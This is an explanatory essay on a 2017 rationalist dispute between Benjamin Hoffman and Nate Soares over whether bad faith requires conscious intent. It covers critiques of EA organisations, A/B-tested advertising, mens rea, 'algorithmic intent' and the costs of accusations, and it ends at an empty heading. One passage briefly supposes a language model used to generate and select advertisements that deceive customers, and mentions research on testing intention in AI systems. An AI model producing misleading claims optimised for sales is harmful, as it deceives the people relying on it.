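# Benquo's "Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling"

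## The 2017 dispute over presuming good intentions

*Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* is a short essay that Benjamin Ross Hoffman, who writes as Benquo, published in spring 2017 on his blog Compass Rose and on the forum LessWrong. Hoffman argued that people can deceive others and act in bad faith without consciously meaning to. He was responding to Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares had recently asked his friends to presume that the people they were quarrelling with meant well.

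Both men wrote for two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early institutions included GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. One reader in the LessWrong thread under *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* thought the two communities were allied but had never merged, since rationalists cared mostly about accurate belief and effective altruists about being a real force for good. Hoffman complained, roughly, that the altruists' organisations had begun to fall short of the rationalists' standards.

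In ordinary use, people act in good faith when they are honest about their beliefs and aims, and in bad faith when they misrepresent either. Dictionaries and lawyers usually add that the misrepresentation must be deliberate. Merriam-Webster's legal definition of good faith, for example, includes the absence of any intent to defraud. A later LessWrong post, *“Bad faith” means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs*, gives the standard examples of a company negotiator who meets with a union with no intention of compromising and a prosecutor who argues a position he knows to be false. Hoffman dropped the requirement of intent, and some of the resistance he met came from readers who did not accept that change.

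### Hoffman's criticism of EA organisations

Hoffman had worked for a year at GiveWell and its offshoot the Open Philanthropy Project, which advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on how to give away billions of dollars. In the last part of his series *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, he wrote that he had left on good terms and that GiveWell was probably more honest than most people he knew.

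Hoffman's essay on bad intent links to two earlier criticisms without giving their titles. Of the pieces he had published by then, *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, from April 2017, was the freshest in readers' minds. It opens with a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart on which she could earn stickers for eating vegetables and going to bed on time. One morning she covered the whole chart with stickers herself and expected praise. Hoffman thought effective altruism had reached the same stage. GiveWell had won trust with careful predictions of how much good a donation would do, but it measured its own success by website visits and the money donors moved on its advice, both of which reflected how much people trusted it. The Open Philanthropy Project relied on that trust to make more speculative grants, and then gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, mainly for the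 influence that came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. Meanwhile, the Centre for Effective Altruism had launched four funds that let donors delegate their giving decisions, and staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy managed all four. Hoffman called the pattern a moral confidence game, in which past promises and trust stood in for a track record and justified asking for more trust.

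Hoffman's most concrete case was VillageReach, a charity that helped with immunisation logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell had once estimated that it could save a life for $1,000, and donors gave it over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell dropped it from its top list in late 2011, citing limited room for more funding on its public page. When Hoffman asked by email for a retrospective, GiveWell told him that it had found problems in the scale-up work and reasons to doubt its original conclusion about the pilot. GiveWell still counted the money on its impact page. The case is weaker than it first looked, because a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* found a GiveWell blog post from March 2012 which openly said that a re-examination of the pilot had raised significant questions. GiveWell had disclosed its doubts, but not where a donor looking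 up the charity was likely to find them, so a donor could still come away with the wrong idea.

The long comparison with Bernie Madoff and Ponzi schemes lost Hoffman some goodwill. One reader warned that it would lead people to expect an accusation of intentional fraud, and Hoffman, in a comment on the EA Forum, called "Compared to a Ponzi scheme" an unfortunate compression of his argument. Another reader's remark was closer to the later dispute. It said that Charles Ponzi had found a real arbitrage in postal stamps, though one that was hard to cash in, and that he may never have intended to deceive anyone and may have been fooling himself too.

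An earlier post, *Matching donation fundraisers can be harmfully dishonest*, makes a narrower accusation. In a matched fundraiser, a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give, up to some limit. Often the large donor would have given the money anyway, so the match adds nothing. Even when the match is real, Hoffman argued, the arithmetic is misleading. Suppose Alice and Bob each give $1 because of a match. Each can reason that their dollar brought in a second one, so each takes credit for $2. Together they claim credit for $4, but the charity has received only $2.

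The double counting can do harm. Suppose Carl and Denise each have $1 to give away, and that charity A produces 3 units of good per dollar and charity B produces 2. Without a match, both give to A and produce 6 units in total. Then B invites Carl to offer a match. He reckons that his dollar will bring B $2 and so produce 4 units of good, more than the 3 it would produce at A. Denise sees the match and reasons the same way. Both give to B instead, and the total falls to 4.

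Hoffman attributed the problem to fundraising "best practices". He argued that advice that works for any organisation must also work for those with terrible programmes, so it is unlikely to involve making programmes easy to judge. A fundraiser who follows it can therefore mislead donors without deciding to. He had made a related argument in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*: if Good Ventures was only partially funding GiveWell's top charities in order to attract other donors, the strategy was "inherently deceptive", because it relied on what it led those donors to believe.

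Hoffman reported that critics often asked how he could say such a thing when they had personally assured him that their organisation never held a secret meeting in which it resolved to lie. He thought this was beside the point, since anyone can observe how an organisation talks to the public. The wording is his own slightly mocking paraphrase, but it suggests that his critics took him to be alleging a conscious plan to deceive.

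People had been arguing since January about how critics should behave. Sarah Constantin, a blogger in the same circles, had written "EA Has A Lying Problem", and Benjamin Todd, who ran the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that criticism should face a high burden of proof because memorable but unfounded criticism had destroyed organisations. In *Response to criticism*, Constantin (2017) doubted that this was a good policy and referred readers to Hoffman's objections. She also conceded that she had exaggerated Todd's view. He opposed adversarial criticism and thought critics should privately ask organisations to change their policies instead of lambasting them in public.

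### Soares's "Assuming Positive Intent"

Soares's essay, *Assuming Positive Intent*, names none of the people in these quarrels. Several friends had independently told him that they felt under attack in conversation, and several that they had begun to doubt whether the people they were talking to meant well. He started from an observation, which he found in Freud and the blogger Scott Alexander, that people who agree on almost everything feud far more than people who agree on almost nothing. Soares guessed that such feuds often start when people can no longer believe that the other side is acting in good faith.

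Soares used "good faith" to describe a person's motives in conversation. A well-intentioned partner may be curious, working hard to follow your argument, or struggling to show you something important you have got wrong. An ill-intentioned one may be explicitly trying to embarrass you in front of people whose favour they want, to link you in listeners' minds with something distasteful, or to manipulate what you do. Soares put these motives on a single scale and admitted that the category was messy. He treated the heat of a conversation as a separate matter, since a frustrated friend can raise their voice and still be on your side. He applied the word "explicitly" to every example of malice, so someone who manipulates people without noticing would presumably land near the good end of his scale.

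Soares described several ways he could mistake well-meaning people for malicious ones. When he was younger, he assumed malice when he saw someone do a thing that he would do only out of malice. It took him time to imagine that decent people might do the same thing because they saw the world differently or had a different way of coping with insecurity. He still misjudges people who resemble him in most respects, because he intuitively models them on himself. He has also trained himself to recoil from certain mental habits, such as hunting for a route to the conclusion he already wants. When someone does what he could do only through such a habit, he gets a visceral sense that the person is bad.

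High stakes also make it harder for Soares to presume good intentions. He protects some things whose limits outsiders cannot easily see, such as a MIRI colleague whom visitors must not distract in certain situations. People therefore cross those limits innocently and look like adversaries, especially if they seem to gain status by doing so. Soares also finds it hard to believe in people's good intentions when a conversation gets out of his control and they keep mischaracterising his views, even if he knows they are merely excited.

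These mechanisms can produce false suspicion, but they don't show how common it is. Soares judged that from his knowledge of the people involved. He believed that in small high-trust communities almost everyone is almost always trying to do good by their own lights. He offered to bet that, for almost any conflict among effective altruists or rationalists, he could talk to any individual in it and summarise their intentions. The individual would endorse the summary, an impartial observer would agree that it was likely accurate, and the intentions would be laudable. The stakes would have to be fairly high to be worth his effort. The bet is a good test of whether people have a creditable account of themselves, but a poorer test of whether the account is true, because the person under suspicion helps to settle the question and only the observer is independent.

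Soares also argued for protecting the presumption of good intent, which he called a public good, meaning something that everyone can enjoy and from which nobody can easily exclude anyone, such as clean air. A commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that this presumption is valuable because nobody can evaluate everything from scratch, so people who want to make intellectual progress together have to be able to trust one another's honesty. Soares thought that attacking someone's intentions uses up some of that trust for everybody, which he described as burning the commons. He granted that communities do have to deal with ill-intentioned people and that doing so is often worth the damage, but he suspected young communities of doing this damage on false premises.

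Soares himself limited the claim. He did not hold that good intentions lead to good results, and he would not infer that someone has bad intentions because they are gaining status, prestige or power. He wrote that people can mean well while acting on evolved tendencies that raise their standing, and that wanting status makes someone no worse an ally than wanting money or good food.

Some of Soares's friends had hinted that doing things with bad consequences is as bad as having ill intentions, and deserves similar treatment. Soares thought this was very wrong. If one person believes that another's reasoning is mistaken in some domain, the two can look for the source of the disagreement and both move closer to the truth. Once either believes that the other is an adversary, this kind of discussion breaks down, and in his experience the trust it requires often never comes back.

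Soares therefore advised anyone who begins to doubt the intentions of a fellow rationalist or effective altruist to second-guess the doubt, get curious, and ask the other person to describe the world in which their actions seem justified. He offered his own reading of the person to anyone still unsure. He also said that ill-intentioned people often admit to ill or at least selfish intent when asked, which could be true only of people who know their own motives. He considered public accusations of ill intent harmful and usually false, so he wanted accusers to first put far more effort into understanding the other person than they would naively think necessary. He did not apply this rule to criticism of someone's judgement, beliefs or actions. He also advised people to learn what makes others doubt their intentions and, if they have lost someone's trust, to find out why before trying to win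 it back, because a hurried repair tends to look defensive.

### Where they disagreed

Hoffman could have accepted most of Soares's bet. He had praised the people at GiveWell in print, and his essay says outright that acting in bad faith does not make anyone intrinsically a bad person. He doubted that the common suspicion of bad faith could be as mistaken as Soares supposed, but he objected mainly to the choice Soares offered between people with bad aims and people who have made a mistake. An organisation whose publicity keeps erring in its own favour fits neither category well. Under Soares's distinction, these errors would count as poor judgement as long as the staff meant well. Hoffman thought incentives had shaped the pattern, so it was not a mistake, whatever the staff felt about it.

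The title originally called bad intent a "behavior". A reader, Alexander Gordon-Brown, objected on Facebook that bad intent is by definition a feeling, and that bad faith normally includes it. Hoffman said that he should have written "disposition", and he changed the title on 1 May 2017. The new word suits his argument better, because a single misleading statement is behavior but may be an accident, whereas a disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Gordon-Brown found the revised title more defensible, but still not very defensible.

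Soares judges people's intentions by what they think they are trying to do, which he finds out by talking to them, while Hoffman looks at their conduct and asks what it is shaped to achieve. The same person can have good intentions in Soares's sense and bad intentions in Hoffman's. In 2017 Soares wanted critics to refrain from public accusations unless they had strong grounds for alleging bad intent in his sense. Hoffman thought bad intent in his own sense was enough to justify speaking up, a position Soares moved towards six years later in *Enemies vs Malefactors*.

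## How someone can deceive without meaning to

Hoffman argues that someone who chooses a message for its effect on others, without checking whether it is true, will often mislead them. Something has to impose honesty as a constraint on that choice. When an organisation's public statements keep distorting the truth, something is probably rewarding the distortion. An observer can therefore call the statements deceptive without knowing what anyone at the organisation believes they are doing.

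### Letting sales choose the words

Hoffman's example is a business that A/B tests its marketing, showing different versions to different people and keeping the one that attracts the most customers. He argued that if nobody asks why the winning version works, the business is just saying whatever brings in customers. Most possible claims are false, so a business that chooses claims without regard to truth will tend to end up with false ones, even if nobody decides to mislead.

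Suppose a mattress company tries ten claims, two of which are true, and publishes the one that sells best. If truth makes no difference to sales, each claim is equally likely to win, so the company has an 80% chance of publishing a falsehood. If its advertisement has five claims, each chosen this way from a new batch of ten with two true claims, the chance that all five are true is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

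So far the testing does not favour falsehood. The chance that a false claim wins is just the share of false claims tested, and copywriters who know the product might well begin with eight true claims and two false ones. Hoffman's harsher conclusion, that the strategy amounts to telling whichever lie is most convenient, requires false claims to sell better than true ones. They often will, because they aren't limited to what the mattress can do. Suppose the best true claim, a washable cover, brings 60 orders per 1,000 visitors, and the best false one, a cure for back pain, brings 90. With enough visitors, the false claim will win almost every test.

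The result can change if customers can check the claim. Suppose a share *p* of the buyers find out that the mattress does nothing for their backs and return it. The false claim then produces 90 × (1 − *p*) lasting sales, so the true claim produces more once *p* is greater than one third. If a fifth of the buyers find out, the false claim still wins by 72 to 60, but if half do, it loses by 45 to 60, and a company that cared only about sales would end up telling the truth. Hoffman wrote that nothing in the target forces the words to be true, but customers who check can partly force them to be, which is the main weakness of the example. This works only if the company counts returns. If it counts only orders, the false claim wins even if every buyer is later disappointed.

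The argument therefore applies better to charities than to mattress sellers. People who buy a mattress can judge it by sleeping on it, but donors to an immunisation programme in Mozambique never see what they paid for, so there is little to correct a fundraiser's best-performing phrases when they are misleading.

### Lies, bullshit and spam

The mattress company is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting than to lying. In *On Bullshit*, he argued that a liar has to think he knows the truth, because he designs his falsehood around it, while a bullshitter ignores the truth and says whatever suits his purpose. Frankfurt found some of the clearest cases in advertising and public relations, where skilled people use market research and psychological testing to get every word right. He thought bullshit could be true, and compared it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect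 copy but is still objectionable because of how it was made. By that reasoning, a company that happens to publish one of its two true claims has no more regard for the truth than one that publishes a false claim.

Frankfurt's account still involves intention, because his bullshitter always tries to deceive people into thinking he is trying to tell them the truth. The A/B tester may not even try to do that. A reader in the LessWrong thread under Hoffman's essay therefore suggested adding spam as a third category alongside lies and bullshit. A spambot need not contain any model of whether its sentences are true, and it doesn't try to impress anyone. It sends whatever gets people to take a particular action. If nobody at the mattress company thinks about how customers understand the advertisement, its marketing is closer to spam than to bullshit.

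Another reader in the thread distinguished between optimising for truth, optimising for something else without regard to truth, and optimising against truth. This reader thought it was bad form to accuse people of optimising against truth, but sensible to suspect that they are not optimising for it. In practice, disregarding truth can differ little from optimising against it. If the truth would put customers off, a process that selects for sales will avoid it about as reliably as a liar would.

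Someone else in the thread under Hoffman's essay made a similar point about individuals. They argued that if a person's way of deciding what to say pushes listeners' beliefs away from the truth when that is convenient, this differs materially from an unmotivated error, even if the person has never consciously thought about it. Participants applied this to Christian missionaries. A missionary who offers the evidence he thinks most important is making a good-faith error if he is wrong. But a missionary did not seem to be acting in good faith if he told simplified Bible stories and mentioned the problem of evil (why a good God allows suffering) only once his listeners were attached to the idea of God. Asked about environmentalists who leave out the uncertainties of climate science until people have joined the cause, one participant replied that much environmental advocacy, like much religious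 education, is a bad-faith process run by people who are trying to do good.

### Honesty as a constraint

Hoffman thought we should assume that someone's behaviour isn't subject to a given constraint until we have reason to think it is. So the claim "she intends to inform donors" needs support, because it means that something stops her from using misleading statements that would raise more money. At the mattress company, honesty would require somebody to decide to strike out the eight false claims before the test and accept 60 orders instead of 90.

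Aceso Under Glass, a commenter on Hoffman's blog, offered a parallel from family life. Many couples want to share childcare equally after breastfeeding ends, and also want to keep the total work down. By then the baby is more used to one parent, who can comfort it faster, so on any night it makes sense for that parent to get up. The couple will drift away from equality unless they deliberately let the other parent do a worse job for a while. Likewise, a fundraiser who values honesty but always picks the most effective phrase may find after a year that honesty has had no influence on her work.

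Frankfurt was less pessimistic than Hoffman about the default. He wrote that for most people, a statement's being false is in itself a reason not to make it, though the reason may be weak and easily overridden. Hoffman also granted that people sometimes have a shared incentive to inform one another. For example, a person giving a stranger directions to the station usually has nothing to gain by lying. Hoffman's presumption is more convincing for statements that bring the speaker money or influence. It is more convincing still for a testing procedure, which has no safeguard against false results unless someone builds one in.

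Someone can also be careless about truth without doing much harm. Frankfurt retells a story about Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out and told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt took the complaint to be that she wasn't trying to describe her feeling accurately, though he thought the reaction absurdly intolerant. Pascal wasn't trying to get anything out of Wittgenstein, and carelessness about truth is more worrying when the speaker is also trying to control what the listener does.

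### From a pattern to an accusation

Hoffman inferred that an organisation whose public statements tend to distort is following an incentive gradient. Small changes in what it says bring rewards, and it drifts in that direction. He wrote, "I don't need to know your inner narrative."

The strength of this inference depends on how the errors were found and what caused them. Suppose a charity's reports contain eight errors (another invented number), and all eight make the charity look better. If each error was independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But a critic who collected only flattering errors would find the same pattern at an honest charity. One wrong assumption, used in eight places, could also produce it. Hoffman's explanation fits best if the staff recheck disappointing figures and accept pleasing ones without rechecking them. Then the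 charity's own habits produce the pattern, even though everyone there may believe every number.

The back-pain claim increases sales by making people believe something false, so it is fair to call it deceptive, whatever the marketing staff tell themselves. Not every false impression left by a profitable advertisement is deception. Customers may wrongly assume that the man in the mattress advertisement is the company's founder, but if this has no effect on sales, it doesn't explain why the company kept the advertisement.

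### Is there such a thing as a guilty mind?

Hoffman went further and wrote that "mens rea is not really a thing". Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that a crime requires in addition to the act. A commenter who had practised criminal law replied that it definitely exists, and described the four mental states in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for American legislatures. These states would apply to the mattress company's marketing director as follows.

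| Mental state | What the Code requires | The marketing director |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants customers to hold a false belief about back pain |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Doesn't particularly want to fool anyone, but knows that the advertisement will |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the winning claim is false and runs it anyway |
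| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | Never wonders whether the claim is true, though any reasonable director would |

A tester who doesn't bother to find out why customers respond could be reckless if the risk crossed his mind, or negligent if it didn't. Legal terms therefore already cover much of the ground between a plot and an innocent mistake, where Hoffman placed his example. However, the law is more lenient towards people who were unaware of the risk. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a note for law students, ranks four mental states from purpose, the most culpable, down to negligence. If a law does not specify which state an offence requires, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness. The Code also defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so under its definitions neither a reckless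 nor a negligent tester intends to mislead. It allows some offences with no mental element, but these are mostly minor violations or offences under other statutes.

When the lawyer asked what he had meant, Hoffman said that mens rea was philosophically incoherent, because it shouldn't be possible to do something while fully comprehending how it is wrong. That objection doesn't apply to the *Model Penal Code*, under which courts consider what people understood about the facts and the risks, and do not normally require them to have known that they were committing an offence. Hoffman later made a better point, that there is no single guilty state of mind which a court could assess directly in every case. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), a law review article, gives him some support. It reports a description of criminal law as having moved from mens rea to *mentes reae*, or guilty minds,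 and agrees with critics who found the older categories of "general" and "specific" intent vague and confusing.

Self-deception, which means holding a false or slanted belief because of a motive, is a harder case for the law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it is false. So a director who has talked himself into believing that the mattress cures back pain does not know the claim is false, however convenient his belief is. A court could still find him negligent.

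After about a week of such replies, Hoffman revised his position. He wrote that public standards have to apply to conduct, not subjective states, especially since self-deception is common. People could work out what someone in a given position ought to have been able to figure out and acknowledge, and judge the person's behaviour against that. He also somewhat regretted accepting Soares's single scale from good faith to bad, and preferred to talk about different degrees and kinds of bad faith. His new standard is close to negligence, and much easier to defend than the claim that mens rea does not exist.

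It did not satisfy the lawyer, who doubted that any objective standard could separate well-intentioned people from wilfully obtuse ones. Some people commit the sunk-cost fallacy without realising it, sticking with a failing plan because of what they have already spent on it. Others know it is a fallacy and appeal to it anyway to win an argument. The lawyer thought that only the sincere person was likely to be worth arguing with, though both may use the same words.

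### What a disposition predicts

The lawyer wanted to know how a conversation would go from that point, and past conduct isn't enough to predict that. Suppose two charities have published the same exaggerated figure. When someone points it out, one corrects the figure and loses some donations, while the other finds a new way to exaggerate. Their dispositions differed even while their records were identical. To say that a charity is disposed to mislead is to predict what it would do under other conditions, for example that it would exaggerate less if donors started to reward corrections.

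The disposition may also belong more to the organisation than to anyone in it. One commenter on Hoffman's essay dreaded an outcome where people ganged up on individuals who had said misleading things and replaced them with others who had better track records, but left the incentives alone. If the incentives produce the distortion, the replacements will probably come to mislead people too.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea to define intention in a way that researchers can test on AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action once another action was certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to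 get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he could get the money without a fire. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

Suppose customers would believe in the back-pain cure whatever the company said. The company could then drop the false claim and sell just as many mattresses, so on this test it intends the false belief as a step towards the sale. But Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition: a behavioural one, based on how an agent's behaviour adapts, and a subjective one, based on the agent's own picture of the world. They prove that the two agree under strong assumptions, including that the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it would still choose well if its circumstances changed. A marketing team that has never thought about its customers' beliefs may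 not meet that condition. It could intend the false belief in the behavioural sense but not in the subjective one, which is close to the difference between Hoffman and Soares.

Just looking at an organisation's record, as Hoffman proposed, is therefore not always enough, because what an organisation did under one set of rewards is only indirect evidence of what it would do under another. A critic learns more by watching what the organisation does after someone points out an error, or after the organisation no longer benefits from it.

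### Algorithmic intent

Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, relied on this kind of evidence in 2020 when he proposed the term "algorithmic intent". Someone has algorithmic intent if their behaviour is optimised for a result, whether or not they are aware of it. Davis contrasted this with random mistakes, such as forgetting to carry the one and getting 161 when adding 143 and 28. The person gains nothing from the wrong answer and corrects it when someone points it out. An algorithmically intended error tends to come back after correction, perhaps in a new form, and keeps favouring the same result.

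One of Davis's examples is a father who tries to talk peacefully with his unruly teenage son but is afraid of losing his temper. The father does not plan to threaten the boy, but he is likely to "lose control" precisely when being peaceful isn't getting him what he wants, and such anger tends to make other people give way. If he lost his temper just as often when his son was doing as he asked, tiredness would be a better explanation.

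A single incident is much harder to interpret. Davis imagined baking a cake with a friend who asks, "Why did you just add an eighth-cup of vanilla?" He mishears this as "Did you just add" and answers "Yes", which spares him from revealing that he doesn't know what he is doing. The mistake is suspiciously convenient, but Davis admitted that his hearing might just be slow. To find out, he would need to see whether he also misheard questions he was happy to answer.

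Resistance to correction can also be a misleading sign of bad intent, because sincere believers hold on to their errors when they think the critic is wrong. It would be a stronger sign if someone accepted weak evidence for their side but demanded strong evidence against it.

Davis extended the idea to things that have no inner narrative. *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signals of other species to lure prey, and he thought it sensible to call this deception, even though a firefly cannot put its plan into words. He also imagined a company that sells a product to disinfect wolf bites, which gives a customer cancer instead. When the customer sues for fraud, the company argues in its defence that it used GPT-5, then a hypothetical language model, to generate advertisements and selected the one that increased sales the most. No human consciously intended to deceive. Davis hoped that no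 court would accept this defence. A court might not need his concept to reject it, since it could find the managers reckless if they knew that such a filter might well select false claims and used it anyway.

Where does algorithmic intent stop? A reader of Hoffman's essay had already remarked that evolution is itself a massive A/B test with no regard for truth. Someone replying to Davis objected that, by his definition, a man with pale skin "intends" to get more vitamin D from the sun, even if he has never heard of vitamin D. (Other critics complained more generally that he and Hoffman were stretching the word "intent".)

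Another reader answered with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. The reader proposed that algorithmic intent applies only where this stance is appropriate. The stance helps with the father, because someone who knows what he wants from his son can guess when he will shout. It doesn't help with the pale man's skin, which won't darken if he starts taking vitamin D pills and no longer needs the sun. Natural selection may have adapted his ancestors' skin over many generations, but this does not give him a goal. The firefly is a less clear case. Whether the stance is appropriate there might depend on whether an individual firefly adjusts its signals to the prey it meets or only repeats an inherited pattern.

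The intentional stance nearly always works for charities and their staff, so the difficulty is deciding which goal to attribute to them. "It wants to inform donors" and "it wants to raise money" often predict the same statements, so we can distinguish them only in cases where their predictions differ. GiveWell's handling of VillageReach was such a case, and the evidence is mixed. GiveWell blogged about its doubts, which an organisation interested only in donations had little reason to do. An organisation that wanted above all to inform donors, however, would have put those doubts where donors look.

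## When to accuse someone of bad faith

Even if people can deceive others without meaning to, it doesn't follow that anyone should accuse them of it. Soares had asked people to distrust their suspicions of bad faith. Hoffman found this odd because people form such suspicions very readily, and he asked why that would have been adaptive if bad intent were as rare as Soares believed. He allowed that people may misjudge things that were too rare to learn from or too trivial to affect their ancestors' reproduction. But he expected humans to be good at reading one another, so he thought those who wanted to suppress these suspicions should have to provide the evidence.

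### What a false alarm costs

Suspicion of bad faith can be useful even if it is usually wrong. One commenter on Hoffman's blog pointed out that a swindler can ruin you, while suspecting an honest person usually does less damage. This commenter wouldn't have been surprised if the best level of suspicion was three times the actual share of bad actors. Another, G Gordon Worley III, thought that people prefer false alarms to missed threats because false alarms were less likely to kill their ancestors, and that modern life is now safe enough for this preference to be a handicap. If they are right, the strength of the instinct is weak evidence of how common bad faith is.

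Let *p* be the probability that someone is acting in bad faith, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real case. Suspecting the person costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and trusting them costs *p* × *M*, so suspicion is the better policy when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

As an illustration, if *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, suspicion is worthwhile whenever the probability of bad faith is above 10%. But if each false alarm also damages the communal trust that Soares called a public good, and this raises *F* to 9, the threshold rises to 50%.

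Suppose people suspect three times as many others as they should, and the suspects include everyone who really is acting in bad faith. Two of every three suspicions are then false. With *F* at 1, three suspicions do 2 units of harm and prevent 9, so they are worthwhile on balance. With *F* at 9, they do 18 and still prevent only 9. Hoffman told Worley that two false accusations for every true one would not show that people accuse each other too often, but that Soares was making the stronger claim that the accusations were burning the commons. Hoffman and Soares could therefore agree on how often suspicion is mistaken and still disagree about what to do, because Soares thought a false alarm much more harmful. Hoffman thought a miss more harmful than it looks. He argued that a community that waits for unambiguous evidence makes itself vulnerable to manipulation and should expect more of it.

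The evolutionary argument has a gap. Natural selection would have tuned the instinct to the harm a mistake did to the person who made it, but the loss of trust harms everyone, so we should not expect the instinct to be set at the level that is best for a community. It is a better guide to private caution, such as declining to lend someone money, than to public accusation. A false public accusation does more harm than a private doubt, but a true one can protect many people. Both *F* and *M* are therefore higher for public accusations, and the threshold depends on their ratio.

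A LessWrong commenter on Hoffman's essay guessed that family ties and respected third parties once limited the damage that false suspicions did within a tribe, which would make *F* higher today. Hoffman replied that, because of mass media, many of the messages we now receive come from people who don't expect to have to get along with us in twenty years, which would make *p* higher too.

Hoffman wanted to reduce the harm false alarms do, rather than their number. Another reader had compared suspicion of bad faith to the punishment of free riders, which helps keep free riding rare. Hoffman inferred that if people stopped calling out suspected offenders, there might soon be more of them. He wished everyone would "figure out how to chill out about accusations of bad faith". He wrote that most people are at least a little dishonest, and that he was thankful when someone plausibly pointed out his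 own dishonesty because it let him do better next time. Taking accusations more calmly would lower *F* and make weaker suspicions worth voicing. But this works only if the audience takes accusations as lightly as Hoffman did, and it would also make dishonest accusations easier to make.

### Rivals and bystanders

A reader in the same thread argued that our beliefs and statements evolved partly for their effects on others, and that people commonly believe and say bad things about their competitors. Accusations of bad faith are especially attractive for this because they persuade with little evidence. The reader thought Hoffman was largely doing this himself while trying to escape the norms that regulate it. Hoffman admitted that he did not yet know how to stop. The reader's argument also counts against Hoffman's own use of evolution, because if evolution made people good at detecting bad faith,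 it would also have given them reasons to see it in their rivals.

Such accusations are also hard to disprove. When Davis proposed the idea of algorithmic intent in 2020, he admitted that it would probably lead to acrimonious accusations of this kind. If the accused says he believes every word, the accuser can answer that the accused may believe it consciously but is still lying in the algorithmic sense. Davis held that someone who cares about accuracy must not reject a description because it is socially harmful. That is a good reason to keep the concept, but it doesn't require anyone to apply it to a named person on thin evidence.

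Accusations also change how people hear a critic's other points. One reader thought much of *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* was quite good, but could easily remember only the "confidence game" part. This reader saw Hoffman discussing how to have better conversations and trying to evaluate EA organisations fairly, but also making claims that looked much like an attempt to punish them, which made it harder to trust him on the rest. Hoffman objected that this put the whole burden of making the exchange go well on the critic. When he had written in a milder style before, hardly anyone had publicly agreed or said that his points needed an answer.

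Another reader doubted that polite argument would ever have been enough. Uber and United Airlines had just had terrible publicity, and this reader thought that both companies would survive and probably improve because of it, but that criticism that does an organisation no harm is unlikely to change it. Hoffman said he was the only person he knew of who had been accused of arguing in bad faith in the discussion around Soares's essay.

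Gordon-Brown objected to the title partly because he thought it was unfair. He wanted to keep a term for people who deceive deliberately, such as a partner who cheats and covers it up, or an insurance salesman who sells a policy he knows the customer doesn't need. He thought such people were extremely common. If critics stretch "bad intent" to cover an organisation that has drifted into flattering itself, the organisation gets some of the condemnation the cheat deserves. He called this a basic rhetorical trick. He didn't think Hoffman had intended it, but he found it unfortunate in an essay about honest communication.

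### Widening the word "lie"

A similar dispute broke out in 2019 over the word "lie". Jessica Taylor, another writer in these circles, had described forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon as a scam. Scott Alexander responded in *Against Lie Inflation* that people should reserve "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. He would listen to someone who suggested he was biased, but if they called him a liar he would get angry and probably attack them. He also expected people to apply a wider definition selfishly, calling their opponents liars and their friends decent people with ordinary failings.

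Davis replied that the prospect of an angry reaction might be a reason to keep quiet, but not to change what the word means. If a man's statements mislead people who trust him, and he could reasonably have avoided this, a gentler definition doesn't make the statements less misleading. Davis accepted Alexander's worry that a critic might show that someone was a liar in the wide sense and then treat him as one in the narrow sense. But he pointed out that defenders can do the reverse and pass off real lies as lesser faults. He quoted an account of a workplace where staff falsely told clients that a feature already existed and that other clients were using it. The person who described it thought that colleagues had persuaded themselves they weren't lying.

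Someone defending Alexander's definition compared it to a rule in a programming language. If programmers will keep forgetting to end each line with a semicolon and crashing their programs, that is a good reason not to require semicolons. Definitions are partly a matter of choice, so it seems reasonable to consider their consequences. But while a wide definition makes unjust accusations easier, a narrow one makes it easier to excuse convenient falsehoods.

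Another reader tried to locate the boundary with the example of someone who says he will arrive in ten minutes but takes twenty. If he would have immediately said "twenty" to a bystander with nothing at stake, he lied, even if he didn't think of it as lying at the time. He didn't lie if he would still have said "ten" because wishful thinking had skewed his estimate. This test is more lenient than Hoffman's toward people who have fooled themselves, but neither depends on what the speaker felt.

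Another solution, from *On Lies and Liars*, is to use "liar" for a pattern of behaviour on a particular subject. Calling someone a liar about his company's sales would mean that, for now, listening to him on that subject will make your beliefs less accurate. In practice, Davis tended to frown on "lie" and "fraud" where intent was hard to establish, and to prefer words like "misleading", so he and Alexander might often have described the same conduct in the same terms.

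### Naming the conduct

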